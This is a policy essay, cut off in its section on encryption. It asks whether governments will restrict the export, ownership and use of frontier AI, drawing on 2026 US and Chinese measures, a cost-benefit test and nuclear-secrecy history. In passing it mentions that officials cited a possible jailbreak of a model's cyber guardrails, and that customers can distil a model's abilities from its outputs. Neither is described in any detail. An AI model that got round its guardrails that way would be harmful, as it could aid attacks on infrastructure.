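# Will governments restrict the movement, ownership and use of frontier AI as its value rises?

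## What it means for a government to draw a boundary around an AI system

A government draws a boundary around a technology when it bans, or requires official permission for, actions such as exporting it, selling the company that makes it, or releasing it to the public. Governments have done this with nuclear know-how, encryption, fast computers and satellites. The question is whether they will do the same with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as its economic and strategic value grows.

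Until recently, governments mostly restricted chips. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that US controls had fallen mainly on the hardware that powers AI, with a few narrow rules on software. In 2026 the two leading AI states, the US and China, both moved to restrict models themselves. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list that would ban or restrict the export of 23 AI technologies, including some large models (summarised in English by Global Times, 2026, *China adds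 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*).

### The parts of an AI system

The term "AI system" covers several things that differ much in how easily a government can control them at a border. The most basic are chips, the specialised processors installed in data centres by the tens of thousands. They are physical goods, so a customs officer can in principle stop them.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They make up the model itself, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), stored at one byte each, form a file of about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Training and running a model also takes code and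 know-how. The know-how includes which data to use, which training methods failed, and how to keep a run of several months from collapsing, and much of it exists only in engineers' heads and internal documents.

Most users have only hosted access, which means that they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Developers also build agents, which are programs that let a model plan a long task and carry it out with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent can be valuable even when its maker did not train the underlying model. Finally, there is the company that owns these things, and its staff, who can resign and move.

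Lawmakers have to pick among these parts, because an official needs something definite to inspect and an exporter needs to know what requires permission. The choice matters because the system's value can often be transferred through whichever part the rule does not name. Chips are the best-documented case. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China gets around AI chip controls through the cloud, where a Chinese firm that cannot import a restricted chip can rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. Renting gives the firm most of the chip's value without moving the chip. The committee wants tighter controls, which may be a reason to discount its finding somewhat, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also calls remote access a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. It describes a bill in Congress that would bring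 some forms of remote access to US-hosted computing within export-control authority.

The Chinese draft is broader. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), groups the 23 AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

### Movement, ownership, and release or use

Governments can draw three kinds of boundary around an AI system, usually through different laws and offices. A boundary on movement controls what may pass from one country to another and is usually set by export law. A boundary on ownership controls who may buy or control the developer, wherever the system's files are, usually through security reviews of foreign investment. A boundary on release and use controls whether a model may be released at all and who may do what with it, and it can bind users at home as much as users abroad.

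The United States took a mild step of this last kind on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, an executive order invited developers to show certain advanced models to the government before public release, for a review of up to 30 days. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Such a review does not distinguish between domestic and foreign users, so if it delays a model's release, American users such as hospitals must wait too.

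These categories are less clear when applied to actual events. Copying a weights file to a server in another country is about as clear a case of movement as AI offers. Unlike shipping a machine, though, it leaves the original in place and may take only hours, and the government has no practical way to recall the copy if it ends up in the wrong hands. Ownership does not change if the developer owns the foreign server. Chinese officials have taken server ownership into account. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who said that deploying a restricted model locally abroad would count as a technology export, but that a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence because the risk there is easier to control. Publishing the weights openly is harder to classify, since it amounts to release at home and movement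 to every country at once.

When a foreign user types a question into a hosted model, the user receives text but the weights do not move. The Chinese ministry does not consider this an export. Its test, as 谢 and 黄 report it, is whether restricted technology passes from inside China to outside, and its spokesperson said the controls on large-model technology do not cover use through an app, a web page or an API (the interface through which other programs call a model). The US order of June did cover this kind of use. HSF Kramer calls it the first time that export controls restricted foreign access to frontier models.

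Both readings have some merit. The Chinese test depends on what the foreigner ends up holding, and a user who has received an answer cannot run the model if the provider closes the account. But the answer itself may be dangerous. If a model writes a working cyberattack, it makes little difference to the victim whether the attacker held the weights. A customer can also collect outputs in bulk and train another model on them so that it acquires some of the first one's abilities, a technique called distillation. In that case, a partial copy of the model does cross the border. On balance, a rule on hosted access is best understood as a boundary on use based on the user's nationality, even when the government enforces it with export law.

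A foreign firm's purchase of a developer changes who can decide to move its files or reassign its engineers, even though no file needs to move on the day of the sale and every customer may keep the same access. China faced this with Manus, a company whose AI agent drew wide attention in early 2025. The journalist 荣 (2026) describes the events in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the US company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security barred the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus declared the arrangement over. The core staff, and presumably much of the know-how, had already left China by the time of the sale. A rule on movement would have had to take effect at least half a year earlier,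 so the government had to act on ownership.

Since 16 October 2026, anyone exporting a technology on China's draft list has had to register first, even though the list is not yet final. Under an announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, registration is required when, among other cases, ownership of a technology passes to a foreign party, the technology is licensed for use abroad, or its owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity, so a sale of shares can count as a technology export.

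### How an export control works

An export control is a law that bans sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Few entries on the list cover a whole field, and most have a threshold, a measurable level below which the control does not apply. China's October draft, which covers solar technology as well as AI, restricts know-how for polysilicon plants only where a single production line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. One of the draft's thresholds for large models is two trillion parameters, the figure that opens 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

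A numerical threshold lets a company work out whether a rule applies to it without guessing how an official will judge, but the number is only a proxy for what the government cares about. A polysilicon line's tonnage is a fair measure of industrial strength. A parameter count is a weaker measure of what a model can do, because a smaller model with better training may outperform a larger one, and any fixed figure soon becomes outdated as the field advances. The Chinese ministry has said that it will take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, in a statement that 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduced in full.

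If an item is on the list and above the threshold, the exporter generally applies for a licence. The agency considers the item, destination, buyer and stated purpose, and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Licensing therefore varies widely in severity, from a presumption of refusal to an automatic licence, which the Chinese ministry describes as close to "file and export at once".

Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The same processor can go into a hospital scanner or a missile laboratory. Governments therefore control who finally receives an item, known as the end user, as well as the item itself. The United States publishes an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need special permission. China's counterpart is its Export Control List. Once the commerce ministry puts an organisation on the list, nobody may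 export dual-use items to it, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). The ministry added names in February 2026 as part of a set of measures aimed at Japan.

US law also recognises "deemed exports", which happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The rule is reasonable for know-how, which people carry with them, but awkward for AI developers, who recruit worldwide. Using a hosted model is even further removed from a conventional export, since the user ordinarily sees neither its source code nor its weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) described the June order's breadth as unprecedented because it shut out foreign nationals everywhere, including those living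 in the United States.

### The American and Chinese systems

The main US statute for dual-use technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It gives authority to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Those regulations include the Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a classification number. Weapons themselves fall under a separate law, which the State Department administers. An American product that isn't on the list can still be restricted, Cremean points out, because controls on end users and end uses apply to it. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

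BIS can act without publishing a rule. Under ECRA, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. Just Security reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as precursors to public rules. It also names ECRA as the most likely basis for the unpublished order to Anthropic. A letter can take effect within hours, which is an advantage if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. But other companies cannot read it, so they cannot tell whether their own products would be treated the same way.

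Before BIS lists an "emerging" technology, ECRA also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would actually slow its spread abroad. The first consideration is close to what trade lawyers call foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer can get an equivalent from another country. Applying these tests, Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, though regulators should keep the matter under review. Under the statute, then, a technology's value alone is not enough to justify a listing. It is less clear how firmly this restrains the government because, as Cremean also notes, American courts tend to defer to agencies on export matters.

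China controls exports through two regimes. The older one, based on the foreign-trade law, is a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports that the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has issued with the science ministry since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and need only register the contract for all others, according to a ministry statement of July 2025 (商务部, 2025). The second regime, based on the Export Control Law of 2020, covers dual-use and military items and has its own control list and yearly licensing catalogue, most recently 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). Under the notice that revised the technology catalogue in 2025, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), any dual-use technology falls under the second regime.

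The ministries put their October 2026 AI proposals in the technology catalogue. Their stated reasons were largely about security, for instance that AI that writes malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure. But the catalogue has a broader purpose. The July 2025 statement refers to protecting economic security and development interests, and that year's revision added methods for making lithium-ion battery materials. CSET, the research centre behind *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, took the addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods. The ministries can thus add a technology to the catalogue because it is commercially valuable, without first classing it as dual-use.

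## Does rising value lead states to restrict AI? The argument, premise by premise

Washington and Beijing each gave their own reasons for restricting models in 2026. A more general argument predicts that such rules will spread and get stricter:

1. Frontier AI is gaining military and economic value.
2. A state can withhold much of that value from others.
3. States withhold such assets when rivals would gain from them.
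4. The leading AI states have the legal and technical means to do it.

Therefore controls will tighten as the value of AI rises.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them covers what a government loses by withholding AI. A government may be able to keep a model from a rival, and want to, but still decide that it would lose too much in sales and goodwill. The argument therefore needs an unstated fifth premise, that the benefit of withholding grows faster than the losses.

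### Premise 1: frontier AI is gaining value

This premise is the least disputed of the four. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put this year's spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion. That figure reflects investors' hopes more than AI's earnings, and they themselves complain of lagging revenues. Although they oppose export controls on models, they concede a good deal on the military side, writing that a Mythos-class model could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed.

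They question who keeps the gains. They compare AI to electricity and expect competition, open access and falling prices to spread the benefits to users everywhere. If so, frontier AI could be worth an enormous amount to the world but rather little to the state where the developer is based. That is plausible for office work and customer service, but less so for offensive cyber operations, where a model that finds a software flaw a month before anyone else may be worth a great deal during that month.

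Value alone does not make an asset strategic, either. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, rate how strategic an asset is by multiplying its importance, externality and nationalization. The externality is the part of the benefit or harm that firms and armed forces leave out of their own decisions. A company that sells to a rival state's weapons laboratory, for example, counts the revenue but not the harm to its own country's security. Nationalization is the extent to which the effect stays with one nation at the expense of others. Because the terms are multiplied, an important asset that scores near zero on either of the other two does not need attention from the highest levels of the state. If the gains from AI spread across borders as fast as Graylin and Rosenwasser expect, the nationalization term is small and the case for control is weaker.

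### Premise 2: a state can withhold much of the value

A state's power to withhold something depends on whether buyers can get it elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why they sometimes can't. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to deal through intermediaries that are already well connected, which makes those intermediaries better connected still. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and most of those hubs are in the United States and other advanced economies. Although the hubs weren't built as weapons, a state with legal authority over one can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). The adversary cannot easily set up an alternative, because it would have to persuade many users to move at the same time.

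The supply chain for AI chips fits this description well. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the American firm Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Newer writing applies the idea to AI models as well as hardware. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. It treats dependence on foreign AI as a future liability comparable to dependence on oil.

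Models fit less well, because Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and a downloadable model comes close to being one. The day after the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as the market's response to the order. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can explain at most the timing of the release and the advertising. This weakens premise 2 more than a reaction to the order would have, because a substitute of some quality already existed when the government acted.

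Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also raises doubts about chip controls. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. Developers also get more of their progress from efficient algorithms and better model design than they used to, so withholding a given number of chips delays them less.

These objections weaken the premise but don't refute it. A smuggled chip costs more than a legal one and comes without the maker's support. Efficient algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few. A substitute that trails the best closed models by some months is not yet equivalent to them. A state can therefore still withhold the newest capability, but only for a limited time, and it can probably withhold chips for longer than models.

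### Premise 3: states withhold such assets when rivals would gain

The most direct support comes from Leung's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which studied what it calls strategic general-purpose technologies. These have many uses and could both create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Leung traced aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States through emergence, commercialisation and consolidation, and examined how the state, firms and researchers dealt with one another in each phase. Leung found that the state and firms both put resources into research and a supportive commercial environment, but that as the technology matures, the state consistently tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, talent and products to adversaries overseas.

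Leung predicted from this pattern that the US government would turn to export controls on AI, and that they would have limited effect on software, cost firms money and provoke a backlash from companies and scientists. The first prediction has clearly come true, but it was less bold than it looks, because in November 2018 the Commerce Department had already named AI among the emerging technologies it might control, in eleven categories from neural networks to chipsets. Three American cases are also weak evidence of how states in general behave. Leung deliberately made the predictions conservative and allowed that AI could break the pattern, either because a single firm became too rich to constrain or because tension with China let the state direct its firms more successfully than before.

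The security dilemma, a concept from international relations, offers a reason why such a pattern might hold beyond America. A step that one state takes to protect itself makes another less secure, the other responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. For example, a government might reserve a powerful cyber model for its own agencies, intending only to repair its own networks. The same model can find holes in a rival's networks, and the rival has no good way to check which use the government intends. The rival will probably speed up its own programme and keep its own advances at home. The dilemma supports premise 3, but it is also a reason to doubt that controls are wise, because a rival may respond to an export ban too. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that this has happened with chips, and that three years of restrictions may have pushed China into building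 a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies and giving it away. That is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what Chinese firms would have done with free access to American chips.

#### Does diffusion matter more than invention?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case against guarding inventions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity shifts power toward the country that spreads it through its whole economy fastest, and that where it was invented matters much less. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States gained more by applying basic chemical processes across many industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster through American businesses. In each case, the spread was limited by how many people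 had ordinary engineering skills. On this view, a government that wants to stay ahead should train engineers, and it gains little by keeping a few brilliant inventions from leaking.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the theory with Ding. Drezner objects that nobody can predict which technologies will become general-purpose, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, far longer than any politician plans for. He also thinks the theory leaves out politics. Wei and Solingen want more attention to the "political firewalls" governments put up against diffusion, and to the international system around each country. They also ask why a dominant power would let its technology spread, as the United States did with China for several decades.

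That last question is awkward for premise 3, because if states withhold valuable assets from rivals, America's long tolerance needs explaining. One explanation is that Washington did not then see China as a rival whose gains would hurt it. This may well be right, but it comes close to defining a rival as any country a state chooses to restrict, which would make the premise true by definition. Testing the premise requires a measure of rivalry that is independent of the controls, such as military planning or alliances.

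Ding's reply to the reviewers strengthens the argument that governments will restrict AI, whether or not they should. Ding writes that the United States is well placed to win the race to spread AI, but that its policymakers are fixated on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China. Ding suggests that this is partly political, because policies that protect a leading industry benefit a smaller and less diverse group, which is easier to organise than the many people who each gain a little from policies that favour diffusion. Governments may therefore restrict AI even where, under a better theory of national power, doing so would be a mistake.

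Diffusion and denial also conflict less than the debate implies. Ding's theory is mostly about spreading a technology at home, and a state can do that while withholding it abroad. China is the obvious example. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call Chinese AI strategy "diffusion-forward" in a forthcoming paper previewed by Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, and the Chinese government drafted an export list in October. The two aims conflict only where a control also slows adoption at home, for instance by driving away foreign students and engineers.

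Comparisons with older technologies also lead to different forecasts. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better model for AI and chips than nuclear technology, because private companies dominate the field and supply chains are fragile. States try to keep bomb designs from nearly everyone, whereas they mostly sell oil or secure supplies of it, and only sometimes cut others off. If AI resembles oil, premise 3 describes an occasional threat more than a settled policy.

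### Premise 4: states have the legal and technical means

A government benefits from controlling a hub only if it can give the hub orders, so Farrell and Newman include domestic institutions as a separate condition in their theory. They compare two networks to show that these institutions matter. In financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies had the institutions both to obtain information and to cut others off. Washington could demand information from internet companies, but it had no institution through which it could make them exclude another country.

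The June order looks like an attempt to fill that gap with export law, since a hosted model is an internet service. Anthropic complied, but it could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

The legal means are less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing for the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, "novel and uncertain". The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule BIS explained that potential access is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing, which hosted access resembles, as a service outside the regulations. The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort,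 and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

However, a government can restrict access even when its legal authority is uncertain. The lawsuit that Harvard Law Review cites came on 23 June, eleven days after the order had cut off access. The law could also change. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) reports that lawmakers and regulators continued to consider export controls and licensing for the most powerful systems after Anthropic's models became available again. Premise 4 therefore holds as a description of what governments can do quickly, but it is much less certain that a lasting rule on hosted access would survive in court.

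### The missing premise: benefits must outgrow costs

A simple test brings in the costs. Let *q* be the share of a rival's access that a control blocks, *V* the rival's monthly gain from access, and *L* the number of months until the rival has an equivalent from elsewhere. Let *C* be what the control costs the state that imposes it, in lost revenue, lost influence and retaliation. The state should restrict when

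*q* × *V* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the total gain that the control denies the rival. The figures in the table are illustrative, and readers can treat *V* and *C* as billions of dollars.

| Case | *q* | *V* | *L* | Gain denied | *C* | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 18 | 25 | No |
| Long lead | 0.6 | 10 | 7 | 42 | 25 | Yes |
| Short lead, value and cost double | 0.6 | 20 | 3 | 36 | 50 | No |
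| Long lead, value and cost double | 0.6 | 20 | 7 | 84 | 50 | Yes |
| Value and cost double, control leaks more, rival catches up sooner | 0.45 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 50 | No |
| Value triples for military reasons, cost rises a little | 0.6 | 30 | 3 | 54 | 30 | Yes |

With the starting values, a control is worthwhile only if the lead exceeds about 4.2 months (25 divided by 6). Doubling the value of AI doesn't change that threshold if the cost doubles too. That is a reasonable first guess for commercial value, because a foreign customer would have paid more for a more valuable model. Rising value can even make a control stop being worthwhile, as in the fifth row, because it gives smugglers more reason to evade the control and rivals more reason to invest, so *q* and *L* may both fall.

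The last row shows how the original argument could still be right if it is limited to military value. Military value may rise without much effect on sales, because few of a developer's customers buy AI for uses such as attacking a power grid. When *V* grows for that reason and *C* hardly changes, even a three-month lead justifies a control. The long delays Ding describes also support this narrower argument. A rival needs years to work a new technology into its factories, so a few months without it do little harm to the rival's economy, while an intelligence agency can use a better hacking tool at once.

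The formula also assumes that each unit of gain to the rival is a unit of loss to the controlling state. A government that gives a rival's gain only half that weight would get 21 in the long-lead case and would leave the model on sale. For an ally, the weight may be close to zero or even negative, since an ally with better cyber defences is an asset. The June order still covered allies, and by this test that part of it brought losses and almost no benefit.

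Some of the harm also outlasts the control. The order ran for 18 days, or 0.6 of a month, so at the illustrative rates it denied a rival 3.6 (0.6 × 10 × 0.6). But Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that local AI offerings can cost 10 to 30 per cent more, and argues that Washington has made this premium easier to justify. The revenue lost when foreign buyers switch to local offerings does not return when the order ends. Graylin and Rosenwasser probably overstate another harm when they write that the ban locked most engineers at American labs out of their own flagship models. They cite a foreign-born share of technical staff of up to 70 per cent, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents, and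 Harvard Law Review notes that the order's definition of a foreign national excluded them.

Retaliation is the hardest part of *C* to estimate. A state that restricts supplies others depend on gives them a reason to do the same. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and American models run on chips whose production depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

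Governments may find ways to lower *C* instead of either allowing or banning sales outright. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which different countries get different versions of the same American system. The developer would keep most of its revenue, and the state would hold back only the most sensitive abilities. If policy goes this way, rising value would lead to more restrictions, each withholding less. Tiering would also ease a contradiction that NCUSCR's *Open or Closed?* finds in American strategy, which promotes the spread of American AI while locking down the most advanced systems.

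### Is the system valuable or dangerous?

The argument so far assumes that a state restricts AI because a rival would benefit from it. A state may also restrict a system because it fears what any user, including its own citizens, could do with it. The same cyber model can raise both concerns, and officials have good reason to mention both. But the two motives lead to different policies, and the test above works only for the first motive.

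How much access a restriction needs to block depends on the reason for it. If the worry is a rival's economic gain, blocking 60 per cent of access removes roughly 60 per cent of the gain. If the worry is an attack on a hospital network, one unblocked attacker may do most of the damage, so a control that lets through 40 per cent could be close to useless. The reason also affects how long the restriction matters. For a valuable asset, it matters until the rival has an equivalent, while for a dangerous one it matters until the developer has fixed the safeguards or defenders have repaired the weaknesses, which could take a few weeks.

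The June order contains evidence for both motives, danger and value. Officials cited a possible way of getting round the models' cyber guardrails (a jailbreak), and the restriction ended after 18 days. That fits danger much better than value, because denying a rival an economic asset for 18 days achieves almost nothing. The think tank CEPA reports that the White House called the bans "a last resort", and that they turned a voluntary review of new models into required oversight. But the order was aimed only at foreigners, and a dangerous model is dangerous in American hands too. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, without saying which uses the models made possible. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, a column in the Oman Observer, guesses that Washington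 feared Chinese access to a jailbroken model, which would combine the two motives.

The order's scope is weaker evidence of officials' motives than it seems. Export law covers foreigners but not American customers at home, so a government that was worried about everyone but had only export law available would have written much the same letter. What officials do when they have a choice would be better evidence. Officials worried about danger should lift a control once the safeguards work, even if the model is still the best in the world, while those worried about value should keep it until rivals catch up, though they might trade it away earlier for a concession on something else.

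By this standard, China's draft list seems aimed more at protecting value than at preventing harm, although the ministries gave security reasons for it. The commerce ministry exempts apps and APIs, which are the main way foreigners could use Chinese models to write malicious code. That exemption fits better with an aim of selling the use of models while keeping the technology in China. The ministry's promise to delist outdated technologies is further evidence of this aim, since a model can still do harm after a competitor overtakes it. This evidence is weaker, because a government worried about danger might also drop a control that had become futile.

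How a state treats two kinds of model would show more clearly whether it is protecting value or guarding against threats. The first kind is very valuable commercially but poses no particular threat, such as a model that designs better industrial materials. The second is cheap and mediocre at everything except finding software flaws. A state that restricts the first and ignores the second is protecting value. Outside AI, China has already restricted something close to the first kind. In 2025 it added methods for making battery materials to its catalogue of restricted technologies.

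## What happened with nuclear knowledge, encryption, computers and satellites

The United States has restricted nuclear knowledge, encryption, computers and satellites because of what rivals could do with them, and enough time has passed for the results to be fairly clear. Civilians also wanted each of these technologies, so officials had to decide how much to restrict, and they later changed the limits they had set.

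The effect of an export control depends partly on allies, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. In 1949 the Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members had a common control list and could block one another's exports, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. Soviet technology was far behind the West's when the bloc collapsed, but central planning might explain much of that gap. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict.

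CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps a common control list, but its members cannot veto one another's exports. Each member decides on licences under its own law. Members tell one another when they refuse licences for the most sensitive items, but nothing prevents one member from approving a sale that another has just refused.

### Nuclear knowledge and material

Nuclear secrecy began with the physicists themselves. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American scientists started holding back papers on fission, which would be published later with their original dates so that nobody lost credit. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist, in *Security Classification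 of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American result. Secrecy can hardly achieve more than this, and here it depended on the German error.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put both nuclear knowledge and material under state control. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or using that material to generate power. The Act also made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, with compensation for anyone who already had some. Nobody could export the material or take part in producing it abroad. Officials could not even exchange information on industrial uses with another country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

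Restricted data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment somebody writes it down, without an official decision. As Quist points out, the rule covers private scientists working with private money, who could produce a document that the law forbids them to keep. An early draft of the Act left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found that boundary too hard to draw, and news in early 1946 of Soviet spying strengthened the case for restricting both.

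The ban on sharing applied to Britain too, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. The two countries then ran separate programmes, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* recounts, and Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. Its first successful hydrogen bomb test followed in November 1957, with a yield of 1.8 megatons according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. In 1958 Congress changed the law and the two governments signed a treaty to share weapons information again. The twelve-year ban had probably delayed Britain somewhat, but that delay was of little use to the United States, and the two allies had paid for much of the same work twice.

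Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, the main target of the Atomic Energy Act, from getting the bomb. Helped by spies inside the wartime project, it ran its first test in August 1949, three years after the Act. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, more than eighty years after the first test. Treaties and American protection persuaded many governments not to try, and the difficulty of getting fissile material stopped or slowed others, because enrichment plants and reactors are expensive and hard to hide. Controls on material probably did more to limit the spread of the bomb than controls on information did.

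#### The loosening of 1954 and 1964

By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build power reactors, which they could hardly do without restricted data. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world. Congress had allowed some exchanges with other countries in 1951, and it replaced the whole Act in 1954.

The 1954 Act kept the born-classified rule but relaxed the test for releasing information. Officials could now release data if publication posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required that publication not adversely affect the country's security. From 1955, companies could also apply for permits to see restricted data for civilian business.

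In 1946 Congress treated helping other countries with reactors as helping them build bombs. After 1954 the United States helped other countries build reactors and relied on inspections to catch any diversion to weapons. Quist describes this as implicitly accepting the risk that some of them would make bombs. India confirmed that risk in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water.

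The United States required state ownership of nuclear materials until August 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said the requirement no longer suited a growing civilian industry, but that the government would keep the control it needed over the material. Officials gave up fairly little by ending the requirement because they still had licensing.

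#### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine said everything in it was already public. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge barred publication. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes this as one of the few American court decisions to stop a story by injunction.

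Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the magazine's article wouldn't enable anyone to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American one, which he took as a sign that the ideas were less freely available than the magazine claimed. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk", because a nuclear war would be irreversible, whereas a later court could correct a mistaken limit on the press.

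The five-country figure is weaker evidence than Judge Warren thought. A country without a large weapons industry could not have built a hydrogen bomb even if it had known every concept in the article, and Warren himself had said that such an industry was indispensable.

The magazine soon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already in print, so the injunction kept them from no one, according to a second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. No higher court has ruled on whether the born-classified rule is constitutional. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) are nearly certain that the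 government would have lost and think it withdrew for that reason. That is a guess, and the only judge who ruled sided with the government.

Before 1979 the rule mostly worked because people complied voluntarily. When the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the commission asked them to. Quist knows of only one private party, *The Progressive*, that refused and ended up in court.

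### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the 1970s, the market for encryption was almost entirely military. Then IBM developed a cipher that became a US government standard, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

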